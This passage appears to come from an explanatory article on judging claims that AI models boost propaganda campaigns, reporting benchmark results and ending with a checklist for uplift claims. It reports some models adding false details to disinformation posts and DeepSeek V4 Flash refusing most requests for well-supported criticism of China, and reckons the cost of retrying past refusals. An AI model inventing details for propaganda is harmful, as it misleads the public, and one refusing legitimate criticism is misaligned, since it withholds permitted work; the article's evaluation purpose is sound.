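Claude Haiku's high score partly reflects caution about political posts in general. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but removed most of the harmful content in 35 per cent of its answers. The three Ministral models added false details or otherwise made the claim worse in more than 60 per cent of their answers. Some refusals had little to do with safety. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, complied with only 18 per cent of requests for posts containing well-supported criticism of China.

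An operator can choose the model most willing to write propaganda, so willingness is not the same as uplift. Ministral 14B has well under the 30 billion parameters that Olejnik considers practical on high-end home computers. The industry's average score could improve greatly without affecting an operator who uses a model of this kind.

Refusals also raise the cost of each post before they affect engagement. If a model complied with a random 9 per cent of requests, an operator would need about 11 attempts per post. At Musser's figure of about a cent per attempt, each post would cost about 11 cents, compared with 44 cents for one written by a person. But a model that refuses a claim once will probably refuse it again, and repeated attempts may get the operator banned, so the cost could be much higher. In either case, the score doesn't measure how many posts the operator would have published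 otherwise, or how anyone would have reacted to them. Quelle and colleagues say that they measure a model's propensity for use in a campaign, and that measuring its effects requires a different method.

### A checklist for uplift claims

- **Alternative:** Does the claim say what the operator would have done without AI? A comparison with no campaign measures the whole campaign.
- **Outcome:** Does it measure engagement, or only output, willingness to write propaganda, or persuasion in a survey?
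- **Outsiders:** Has anyone removed reactions from the campaign's own accounts, and separated original posts from reposts?
- **Audience:** Did the AI-written and human-written posts come from accounts with similar followers?
- **Volume:** Does the claim treat twice as many posts as twice the effect? That assumes an elasticity of 1.
- **Selection:** How did the researchers find these campaigns, and would they have noticed a polished one or a complete failure?
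- **Rare hits:** Does the result survive without the most successful account?
- **Size:** How many extra reactions does the percentage represent?
- **Range:** Does the uncertainty include mistakes in attribution and results borrowed from other platforms?
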